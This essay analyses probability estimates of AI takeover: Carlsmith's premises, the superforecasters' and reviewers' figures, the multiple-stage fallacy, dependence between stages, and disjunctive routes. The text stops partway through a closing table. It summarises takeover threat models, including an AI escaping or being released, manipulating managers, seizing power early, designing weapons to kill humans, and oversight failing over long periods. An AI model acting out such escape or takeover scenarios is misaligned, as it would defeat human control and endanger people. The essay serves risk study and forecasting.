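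| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Carlsmith, product so far | Super-forecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
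| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but they gave the fourth a much lower one. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall estimates are close. Carlsmith puts the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at 13.5%, and the superforecasters put it at 10.4%.

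Almost all of the gap comes after that point. Carlsmith gives a disaster on that scale a 40% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and the superforecasters give it 5%. If they adopted his 40% and kept their other answers, their product would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. A forecaster who wanted to persuade Carlsmith, or be persuaded by him, should therefore focus mostly on how well governments and companies would recover after a very large AI disaster. Discussing whether anyone will build the systems would be a waste of time, since the superforecasters already find that more likely than he does.

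The sixth premise accounts for another factor of 2.4 in the disagreement, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. It also doesn't affect the probability of an AI takeover, because a takeover has already happened if the fifth premise is true. Multiplying the answers for the first five premises gives a takeover probability of 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

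The superforecasters' overall estimate of catastrophe was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. Such a gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the median of several products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One answers 10% and 90%, another answers 90% and 10%, and the last answers 20% and 20%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The superforecasters may also have estimated the overall probability directly and arrived at a higher figure than their separate answers implied.

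In response to separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% estimate partly because it covers another 130 years.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to defer to them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

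### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy had also asked academics, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report. Twelve published their reviews, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the highest is nearly four million times the lowest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, gave 65%, and his future co-author Eli Lifland gave 30%. Ben Levinstein gave 12%, Neel Nanda 9%, Christian Tarsney 3.5%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 0.5% and Ben Garfinkel 0.4%.

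The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%. He gave the second premise only 20%, but his total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to the third, that alignment is much harder, and 0.5% to the fifth, permanent disempowerment. Replacing those two with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise his total to 0.7%. Some readers of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* found his figure absurd. One pointed out that very low probabilities are fine in principle, but suggested more caution about very low factors in a product than about very high ones. That seems right, because one very low factor can make the whole product tiny however likely the other premises are, while a factor of 99.9% barely changes it.

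At the other end, Nate Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment is much harder | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares's probabilities are 1.3, 2.7 and 4.8 times as high as Carlsmith's. About two-thirds of the chance Soares gives humanity of avoiding a takeover comes from the first row, the possibility that nobody manages to build such systems by 2070.

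The largest difference is in the last premise and comes from a disagreement about how AI abilities translate into power. Soares thinks an AI system that can reason deeply enough could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, for instance by designing tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill all humans at once. A system that gets 90% of the way to such a design does not have a weapon 90% as good, so there may be little warning. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out poor and improve. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it was years before one could cross the Atlantic. If AI abilities develop in the same way, there will be chances to correct faults, as Collier argued about Sable.

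Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his overall estimate. Like Soares, he was concerned that multiplying many stages biases the result downward.

### A five-stage estimate

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, made a similar calculation in 2025 when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five ways in which humanity could escape and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others fail:

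- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Current training methods are enough to align them (70%).
- Those methods aren't enough, but better ones are (70%).
- A misaligned AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Catastrophe requires every escape to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

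The two alignment stages lower the estimate most. Their probabilities multiply to 9%, and without them the estimate would be 29%. Bentham's Bulldog bases his optimism about current methods mainly on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception. Bentham's Bulldog replies that no one was guiding evolution to prepare humans for contraception, whereas developers can deliberately train an AI in many different situations. He also argues that today's models are mostly friendly and that their written reasoning shows no plans for a takeover. He hopes that, if current methods fail, researchers can run repeated experiments on the same model and use AI to help with the work.

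His critics could accept most of the list and still get a much higher probability. Someone who shares the book's view that AI progress will be abrupt might expect no useful warning and remove the fourth escape, which raises the result to 6.5%. Someone who also thinks current methods have no chance of aligning a superintelligence would get 22%. Harms, a researcher at the institute Soares runs, objected that the multiplication itself biases the result downward.

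Bentham's Bulldog regards 2.6% as frighteningly high and thinks the world should do far more to reduce the risk. The figure covers only misaligned AI. He sees roughly another 8% chance that AI will be used in some other way to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Do uncertain inputs lower the risk?

All of these calculations use a single number for each step, although the people making them are unsure what it should be. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that accounting for this uncertainty makes the risk look much smaller. Bates collected people's probabilities for the steps of Carlsmith's argument, then simulated many possible worlds by drawing a value for each step and multiplying the values. The essay's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and in more than half of the simulated worlds the risk was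 below 3%.

Most simulated worlds come out safe because a single low value is enough to make the whole product low, while a high product needs high values at every step. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that each of six steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, that both are equally likely, and that the steps are independent. There are 64 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
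|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | under 0.01% |

In 57 of the 64 worlds the risk is below 0.7%, and the median is 0.07%. But the average across all 64 is 1.6%, the same result someone would get by setting every step to its average value of 50%. More than half of that 1.6% comes from the single world in which every step is at 90%.

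This is true of any independent inputs, whatever their spread. The mean of the product equals the product of the means:

E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆].

Uncertainty about the probability of each step can therefore greatly lower the median of their product without changing its mean. If the step probabilities tend to be high together, the mean is higher than it would be if they were independent.

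The mean is the number that a person should use as their credence. Imagine a doctor who thinks an operation has a 90% chance of being the safe kind, which kills 1% of patients, and a 10% chance of being the dangerous kind, which kills 41%. The patient's chance of dying is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

It would be misleading to tell the patient that the risk is 1%, even though the operation is most likely the safe kind.

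Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, as commenters on the forum page for *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed out. It is found by multiplying the results from all n simulated worlds and taking the nth root. The simulation's ordinary mean and median were both higher. One commenter defended the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default for combining the forecasts of equally good forecasters, but averaging over possible worlds is a different task. If one world in a thousand had no risk, the geometric mean would be zero even if the other 999 were very dangerous.

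The simulation is more useful as a guide to research. If most of the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether we live in one of them is valuable, and Bates recommends that funders spend much more on this. In the simplified example, discovering that one step has a true probability of 10% would cut the estimated risk from 1.6% to 0.3%, while a true probability of 90% would raise it to 2.8%.

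### The same total for different reasons

A breakdown into steps can also reveal disagreements that aren't visible in the totals. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research organisation both reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave totals of about 2%. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build the dangerous systems by 2070 (10% for the first premise), but thought they would almost certainly do great damage if the first three premises held (95%). The engineer expected the systems to arrive (90%) but thought people would learn from early accidents and prevent a trillion-dollar disaster (10% for the fourth premise).

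The two would react very differently to the same news. If developers built such systems tomorrow, Wallace's answers imply that his estimate would jump from 2% to 17%, while the engineer's would rise only to 2.5%. If the remaining premises up to the fourth then came true as well, including the trillion-dollar disaster, the engineer's estimate would jump to 63% and Wallace's to 75%. (Wallace gave no figure for the sixth premise, so his numbers are for disempowerment.)

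Someone who estimates the total probability directly doesn't have to multiply uncertain guesses, but can't make comparisons like these. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum discussion of his work, Carlsmith replied to a critic of the method. He accepted that splitting a claim into stages can mislead, but argued that leaving it whole can hide how many separate things must be true.

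## When the steps depend on one another

Soares, Kokotajlo and Harms all object that multiplying the probabilities of many stages makes a takeover look less likely than it is. The product rule is exact, so if they are right, people must be putting the wrong numbers into it. Their main complaint is about dependence between the stages. Suppose that each of a commuter's two trains runs late on 20% of days. If the delays are unrelated, both trains run late on 4% of days. But if snow causes every delay and always delays both lines, both run late on 20% of days.

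### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities and getting an answer that is too small. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page that quotes him, warns that people can make almost any claim look unlikely this way, including true ones.

People may multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability of the last stage should assume that every earlier stage has happened, but it is hard to imagine how much one's views would have changed by then. People also avoid numbers near 0% and 100%, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate even if that stage was almost certain. And they may treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. Arbital adds that sceptics have a motive to list more stages, and that readers who have studied overconfidence or the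 conjunction fallacy may find the low estimate especially persuasive.

If an event needs ten stages that each have a true probability of 99%, it has a 90% chance of happening. Someone unwilling to go above 80% for any stage would estimate 11%. But the same reluctance makes the estimate too high when the stages are unlikely. If an event needs five stages that each have a true probability of 10%, it has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, while someone unwilling to go below 30% would estimate 0.24%, 243 times as high. Reluctance to give extreme answers therefore makes a takeover estimate too low only if the true probabilities are mostly higher than people are willing to say, and the two sides disagree partly about whether they are.

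### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the election statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He named six stages that Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In the passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that a 50% chance of surviving each stage gives a 2% chance overall (more exactly, 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%).

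By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's August estimates of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied only a 25% chance. Arbital accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, but identifies the 25% as the probable error. The market price corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Without the market, both numbers might have sounded overconfident.

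Silver had expected Republican leaders to go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump if he got that far. He relied partly on *The Party Decides*, which argues that parties pick nominees who are electable and loyal to their agenda. In December he added a note that the hardest hurdles were still to come. But a party strong enough to stop Trump at the end would probably have stopped him earlier. By January, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver was rereading the book and had concluded that either its theory was wrong or the Republicans were not a functioning party. A weak party would have made every stage easier for Trump, so each stage he survived was evidence that he would survive the next.

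This accounts for only part of Silver's miss. Keeping his 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 75% for the last two together gives

0.5⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 4.7%.

Silver later wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, in a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). To reach even 10%, he would also have had to raise his probabilities for the first four stages to about 60% each. Comparing him with the markets is a little unfair, too, because in August he was estimating Trump's chances given only that Trump had survived four stages, perhaps barely. Traders in March knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals had dropped out.

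Silver changed his mind as Trump stayed in the race. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that his estimate in January 2016, before anyone had voted, was 12% or 13%. His August method would have given 6% with four stages left. This fits Arbital's suggestion that people update more when they see a surprise than when they imagine one.

Other explanations of the error don't involve stages. Morris reports that Silver blamed himself for presenting "subjective odds" as percentages without a statistical model, which he lacked because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. A forecaster who never split the question into stages could have made either mistake. A single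 failed forecast, which critics chose because it failed, can't show that multiplying the probabilities of stages usually gives answers that are too low.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose that the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of five steps towards a takeover has a probability of 90%, or safe, in which case each has a probability of 30%. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give any single step a probability of 60%. Multiplying five of these gives

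0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%.

But the true probability of all five is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 29.6%,

nearly four times as high. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous, which makes the next step more likely. After the first step, for instance, the probability of the dangerous world rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and the probability of the second step becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

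| Step | Probability of the dangerous world beforehand | Probability of this step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

A person who answers 60% for all five steps is right about each step on its own, but wrong to keep using 60% after assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

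Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. An AI that acts openly may be more likely to do a trillion dollars of damage but less likely to keep control afterwards, because people can see what it is doing. The reverse may be true of a secretive AI. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely. The open kind has a 90% chance of doing the damage and a 30% chance of then keeping control, while the secretive kind has a 30% chance of doing the damage and a 90% chance of then keeping control. Each step averages 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 36%, but the true probability is 27% for both kinds.

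### What the steps to a takeover have in common

Several of Carlsmith's premises depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, developers will more often build misaligned systems, their tests will more often miss the faults, and repairs after a disaster will be less likely to work. The competence of governments and companies also affects more than one premise, since institutions that ignored warnings before a disaster may mishandle the response.

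Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that these institutions are competent and a 20% chance that they are weak. Competent institutions have a 10% chance of letting AI do a trillion dollars of damage and, if that happens, a 2% chance of losing control for good. For weak institutions the figures are 40% and 50%. If the disaster happens, the forecaster should then consider the institutions equally likely to be competent or weak, because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4. The chance of a permanent loss of control would be

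0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%.

A forecaster who pictured the disaster but kept their original opinion of the institutions would say 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 12%, less than half as much.

The superforecasters' median estimate for this step was 5%. They may have failed to update in the way just described, or they may have believed that such a large disaster would frighten even weak governments into acting. Either explanation fits the estimate, so a critic would have to read their reasons to tell which applies.

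### Whether the reviewers' answers move together

If people's answers to different premises come from the same few beliefs, those answers should rise and fall together. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for this pattern among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. It converts the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds and calculates the correlation between each pair of premises. More of the correlations were positive than chance would usually produce.

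Reviewers who thought alignment much harder, for example, also tended to think permanent disempowerment more likely. The author suggests that both answers reflect a belief in sudden jumps in ability, which could break alignment methods and also let an AI seize power quickly. Answers about the incentives to build dangerous systems correlated with answers about whether deployed systems would do great damage. Both may reflect a belief that society copes badly with strong incentives.

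The author warns readers to place almost no trust in the calculation. It covers only about a dozen reviewers, leaves one of them out and fills in figures for Soares, who had used three premises instead of six. The significance test also wrongly treats the correlations as independent.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that any individual reviewer had updated too little. It would matter more to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Suppose this reader thinks Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to be right about the three-premise version. Averaging their answers to each premise gives 75%, 65% and 57.5%, which multiply to 28%. But their overall probabilities are 5% and 77%, which average 41%. The reader should use 41%, for the same reason as in the two-world example. If the first two premises came true, the reader's trust in Soares should rise from 50% to 78%, so his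 answer to the last premise should get more weight.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* treats dependence between stages as the main reason why multiplied estimates come out too low. People usually calculate these estimates because somebody disagrees with them, and each stage that comes true is evidence for that person's view of the later stages. Similarly, a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even without knowing what was wrong with the earlier bets. The author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct, but has seen no good evidence that multiplying gives answers that are too low in practice.

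However, reaching a stage that both sides expected gives little reason to trust one side over the other. For example, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070, and Soares gave 85%.

### The case for splitting the claim anyway

Carlsmith added the three-premise version of his argument partly in response to the multiple-stage fallacy. With fewer premises, overly modest estimates have fewer chances to lower the overall probability, yet his overall probability barely changed. In a forum discussion, he warned that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how much has to be true. He also doubted that many people would accept his probability for every premise and object only to multiplying them, and he expected most of the disagreement to be about the premises themselves.

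Kokotajlo's review mostly bears him out. Kokotajlo distrusted the multiplication, but his overall estimate was only one and a half times the product of his own answers, and that product was almost nine times Carlsmith's. (His distrust may already have pushed those answers up, in which case it accounts for more of the gap than this suggests.)

A forecaster in the same discussion defended the method from experience. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, and working through the steps usually lowers their estimate. But the longest chain the forecaster could remember using had four steps, not six.

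People also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities of events in a chain when those events are independent. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis could help explain this. Perhaps people are so used to chains in which one success makes the next more likely that they treat every chain that way.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy when he made his five-stage estimate, and he denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the other escapes had failed. He agreed that "faux modesty" about enough stages can make almost anything sound improbable, but pointed out that people who commit the conjunction fallacy overestimate how likely a combination of events is. He also thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who survives the first three stages will very likely survive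 the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that gives no early warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

That contrast is easier to draw with hindsight. In 2015, Silver considered the later stages the hardest and did not expect surviving the early ones to make them easy. Bentham's Bulldog may be right that his own later stages are still uncertain, but Silver would have said the same about his.

### Harms's rejoinder

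Harms replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well enough. He particularly objected to a remark that many of the steps are very uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each one. Taking an outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without relying on its details. Harms argues that anyone who splits a story into stages is already imagining specific worlds in detail, and can't ignore those details when choosing a probability.

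He illustrates this with a calculation that goes the other way. Suppose that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Nobody knows much about 2093, so 99% might seem a reasonable guess for that year and all the others. The chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century would then be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Repeating a vague default probability across enough stages can produce almost any answer, alarming or reassuring. But Bentham's Bulldog had only five stages, gave them probabilities from 10% to 70%, and argued for several of them, so the example is much more extreme than the estimate Harms was criticising. Harms also accused him of leaving out other ways humanity could lose control.

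The charge of updating too little looks strongest for the two alignment stages. Bentham's Bulldog gives current methods a 70% chance of working, then gives better methods a 70% chance if the current ones fail. That failure would suggest that alignment is harder than he had thought. His estimate for the better methods takes this into account only if he would otherwise have given them a higher chance, such as 85%. Lowering that estimate from 70% to 50% would raise his total from 2.6% to 4.3%.

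### How to check an estimate

Readers can test whether a forecaster has accounted for dependence between stages by asking for each probability twice, once on its own and once assuming the earlier stages have happened. If the two answers are always the same, the forecaster is treating the stages as independent and should be able to explain why. If they differ, the forecaster has adjusted for the earlier stages, though perhaps not by enough.

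Asking about the stages in reverse order is a stricter test, because the product must come out the same:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Suppose a forecaster says that there is a 40% chance that alignment is very hard and, if it is, a 50% chance that humans lose control. The probability of both is then 20%. If the same person puts the overall chance of losing control at 25%, they must also believe that, if humans lose control, there is an 80% chance that alignment is very hard. If they put that chance at 50% instead, the probability of both would be 12.5% rather than 20%, so at least one of their four numbers would have to change.

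A forecaster's record can show whether their probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. If events that someone calls 80% likely happen 95% of the time, six such answers will multiply to 26% when the product should be 74%. Few people have a record on questions like these, but researchers could instead give one group the six-premise version and a similar group the three-premise version, then compare the totals. That would be a better check than Carlsmith's rewriting of his own argument, since neither group would know the other's answers.

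Readers can look for missing routes by asking how likely the outcome would be if one of the stages did not happen. Carlsmith, considering his own list, thought that almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve his last three premises, but that a catastrophe could happen without strong incentives to build the systems, or without alignment being much harder. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

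Nobody can yet check whether the conditional probabilities are correct, but forecasters can state in advance what they would believe after each stage. Silver's August figures implied that he would say 25% after four stages, and by March people could compare that with the market. The superforecasters' median answers imply a 2% chance of existential catastrophe after a trillion-dollar AI disaster, while Carlsmith's imply 38%. If such a disaster happened and the superforecasters then said 20%, the 0.2% product of their 2023 answers was probably too low as well, though some of the change might come from details of the disaster they could not have foreseen.

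## Many routes to takeover and many ways to avoid it

A chain of steps describes one way a takeover could happen. If there are other ways, takeover is more probable than that chain. Flights, for example, are often late, even though any one cause, such as fog, a strike, a faulty part or a missing pilot, is unlikely to delay a particular flight. Many people who expect a takeover similarly accept that each detailed story of one is improbable, but think there are a great many such stories.

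*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to all be true, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. A conjunctive disaster can be no more probable than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as probable as its most likely condition.

### Different stories with the same ending

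Kaj Sotala set out the disjunctive case in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), starts from the usual story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that this story has many burdensome details, but replies that most of them can change without making the world safe.

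An AI might not need to be superintelligent to take over if it were skilled enough at manipulating people, breaking into computers or designing diseases, though how much skill it needed would depend on how good the defences were. It may not need to escape, since its owners might release it to keep up with competitors or because they trust it too much. It could even take over while officially confined to advising a company, if its advice had always been right and no manager dared to overrule it. It may also act before it is sure of winning, because an early attempt with poor odds could be its best chance if a rival AI might move first.

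Sotala's table of alternatives has five features: the size of the AI's advantage, how capable it must be before it turns on people, the source of its abilities, how it gains autonomy, and the number of AI systems. If we count only the broadest options and treat the second feature as either low or high, there are 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations. Many of these are variations on one another, so the large number doesn't by itself make takeover likely. For example, dividing "the AI escapes" into escape by trickery and escape through a software flaw doesn't make escape more likely.

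Not all the combinations end in takeover. In one of Sotala's examples, people hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In another, several weak AI systems rebel in desperation and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He includes the second because he is also interested in disasters that kill ten million people or more, and because such a disaster could leave the world less able to handle the next rogue AI. But humans remain in charge, so it doesn't count towards the probability of takeover.

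Other lists require the same care. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and sort them by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. They point out that human survival logically requires preventing all five, but the same is true of any complete list of ways to die, including very unlikely ones. In some of their futures, humans use AI to kill and the AI does not take over.

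A single chain of steps can miss other routes to takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, overt takeover with an accumulation of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. Ruling out the first doesn't rule out the second. A single step can also happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. A reader who gives that step a 10% probability has to doubt all of those advantages at once.

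### Adding up the routes

If n routes to takeover are independent, and route i has probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of them happens is

P(takeover) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes together. Five independent routes at 5% each give

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The probability that at least one of the five routes occurs is 5% if they always occur together and 25% if no two can occur together. Most real lists fall between these extremes. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they can overlap, since an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more.

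A common factor behind several steps usually makes a chain more probable, but a common factor behind several routes makes it less probable that at least one of them happens. Suppose that all five routes require misaligned AI, which has a 20% chance of existing, and that each route then has an independent 25% chance of working. Each is still a 5% route on its own, but together they give

0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵) ≈ 15%.

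Adding more routes of this kind could never raise the total above 20%. A reader who is fairly confident that developers will solve alignment therefore has little reason to raise their estimate because of a longer list of things misaligned AI could do.

Real risks usually mix both forms, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* acknowledges. Growiec and Prettner give a formula of the mixed kind:

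p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Let p₁ be the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it takes control, p₃ the chance that it is then misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an aligned AI can't be corrected by humans and causes doom anyway. If all four are 50%, the misaligned route contributes 12.5% (p₁p₂p₃) and the aligned route 6.25% (p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄), for a total of 18.75%. Including the aligned route raises the estimate by half, but the total can't exceed p₁p₂, or 25%, because both routes require transformative AI to arrive and take control.

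Blocking one route can open another. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted companies. This may keep them away from people who would misuse them, but it also concentrates power. Wider access has the opposite problem. An estimate of a safety rule's effect should therefore cover every route, including those the rule wasn't meant to affect.

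### When survival is the long chain

Nate Soares made the strongest version of the disjunctive case in July 2022, when he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% within our lifetimes. People had asked how he could be so sure of catastrophe, and he answered that survival depends on several things all going right. A careful developer must have enough time, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the developer must tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, without leaking its technology.

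Soares expected critics to accuse him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that these successes would tend to occur together, because a world competent enough to manage one would be more likely to manage the rest. If humanity has a 10% chance of being competent enough for all of them, it has at least a 10% chance of surviving, however long the list grows. But he considered such competence unlikely, citing the US government's handling of Covid.

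He also conceded that some items could make up for others, so that a very good technical solution might reduce the need for good teamwork or global coordination. This weakens the argument more than it may seem to. Take three safeguards that each have an independent 50% chance of working:

| How the safeguards combine | Chance of survival | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Survival needs all three | 12.5% | 87.5% |
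| Any one of the three is enough | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Two people can give identical answers about every safeguard and still reach opposite conclusions. To find out which conclusion is closer to the truth, they should ask what would happen if one safeguard failed and the others worked. One reader of Soares's list, for instance, complained that it didn't include the premise that a rogue AI would win. If people could defeat an early rogue AI, one alignment failure would not be fatal.

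Eli Lifland raised a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thought that Carlsmith's framing, in which humanity has to avoid a catastrophe, would push estimates down because it leads readers to picture a particular AI system and ask whether that system would disempower humanity. Lasting safety is harder, because it requires reaching a state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that would. Lifland compared this to a board game, where good players aim for positions from which they can be confident of winning.

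Suppose there are 20 developers, each with a 5% chance of deploying an AI that takes over. If the developers are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, though a reader who pictures only one of them will think of 5%. Real developers copy one another's methods, which lowers the figure, and one company's aligned AI might help stop another's misaligned one.

Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity reaches a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys the dangerous systems. Judging by their estimates, they also disagree about how much a single chain of premises leaves out. Lifland got 30% from six premises and expected 35% to 40% for AI catastrophes of any kind, so other routes added five to ten percentage points.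 Carlsmith added only one or two points for routes outside his premises.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists ways humanity could survive powerful AI. Kate Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that this reverses the usual starting point. People normally assume that humanity will continue and ask what could end it, whereas here they assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. This puts the burden of proof on optimists, which Cappelen and colleagues consider an advantage. But it can't change the probability, since the chances of survival and destruction must add up to 100% whichever one is considered first.

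In the first story, a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody builds extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues object that more computing power has so far improved AI fairly predictably, and that AI may soon help improve AI. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems with human-level ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Doubts about today's methods also matter less over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

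The second story is a cultural plateau, meaning a lasting worldwide ban. Governments would have to agree on the danger and then keep to the ban despite the rewards of defecting. An accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and governments haven't banned the machines that cause it.

In the third story, alignment, powerful AI has no reason to destroy people. Indifference to humanity would be enough. But competition for scarce resources or human attempts to keep control could bring even an indifferent AI into conflict with people. Indifference also may not last. If an AI left for space, companies would go back to building ones more useful to them.

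Oversight, the fourth story, relies on people detecting and disabling any dangerous system. Small risks accumulate over such a long period. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 2,000 years is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The risk might not stay constant, since AI could also improve the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues expect safer and more dangerous periods to alternate, with each dangerous period giving AI another chance to destroy humanity.

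One way to estimate the chance of destruction is to multiply the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table illustrates this method with several imaginary forecasters, and its middle four columns show the chance that each story succeeds.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
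| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
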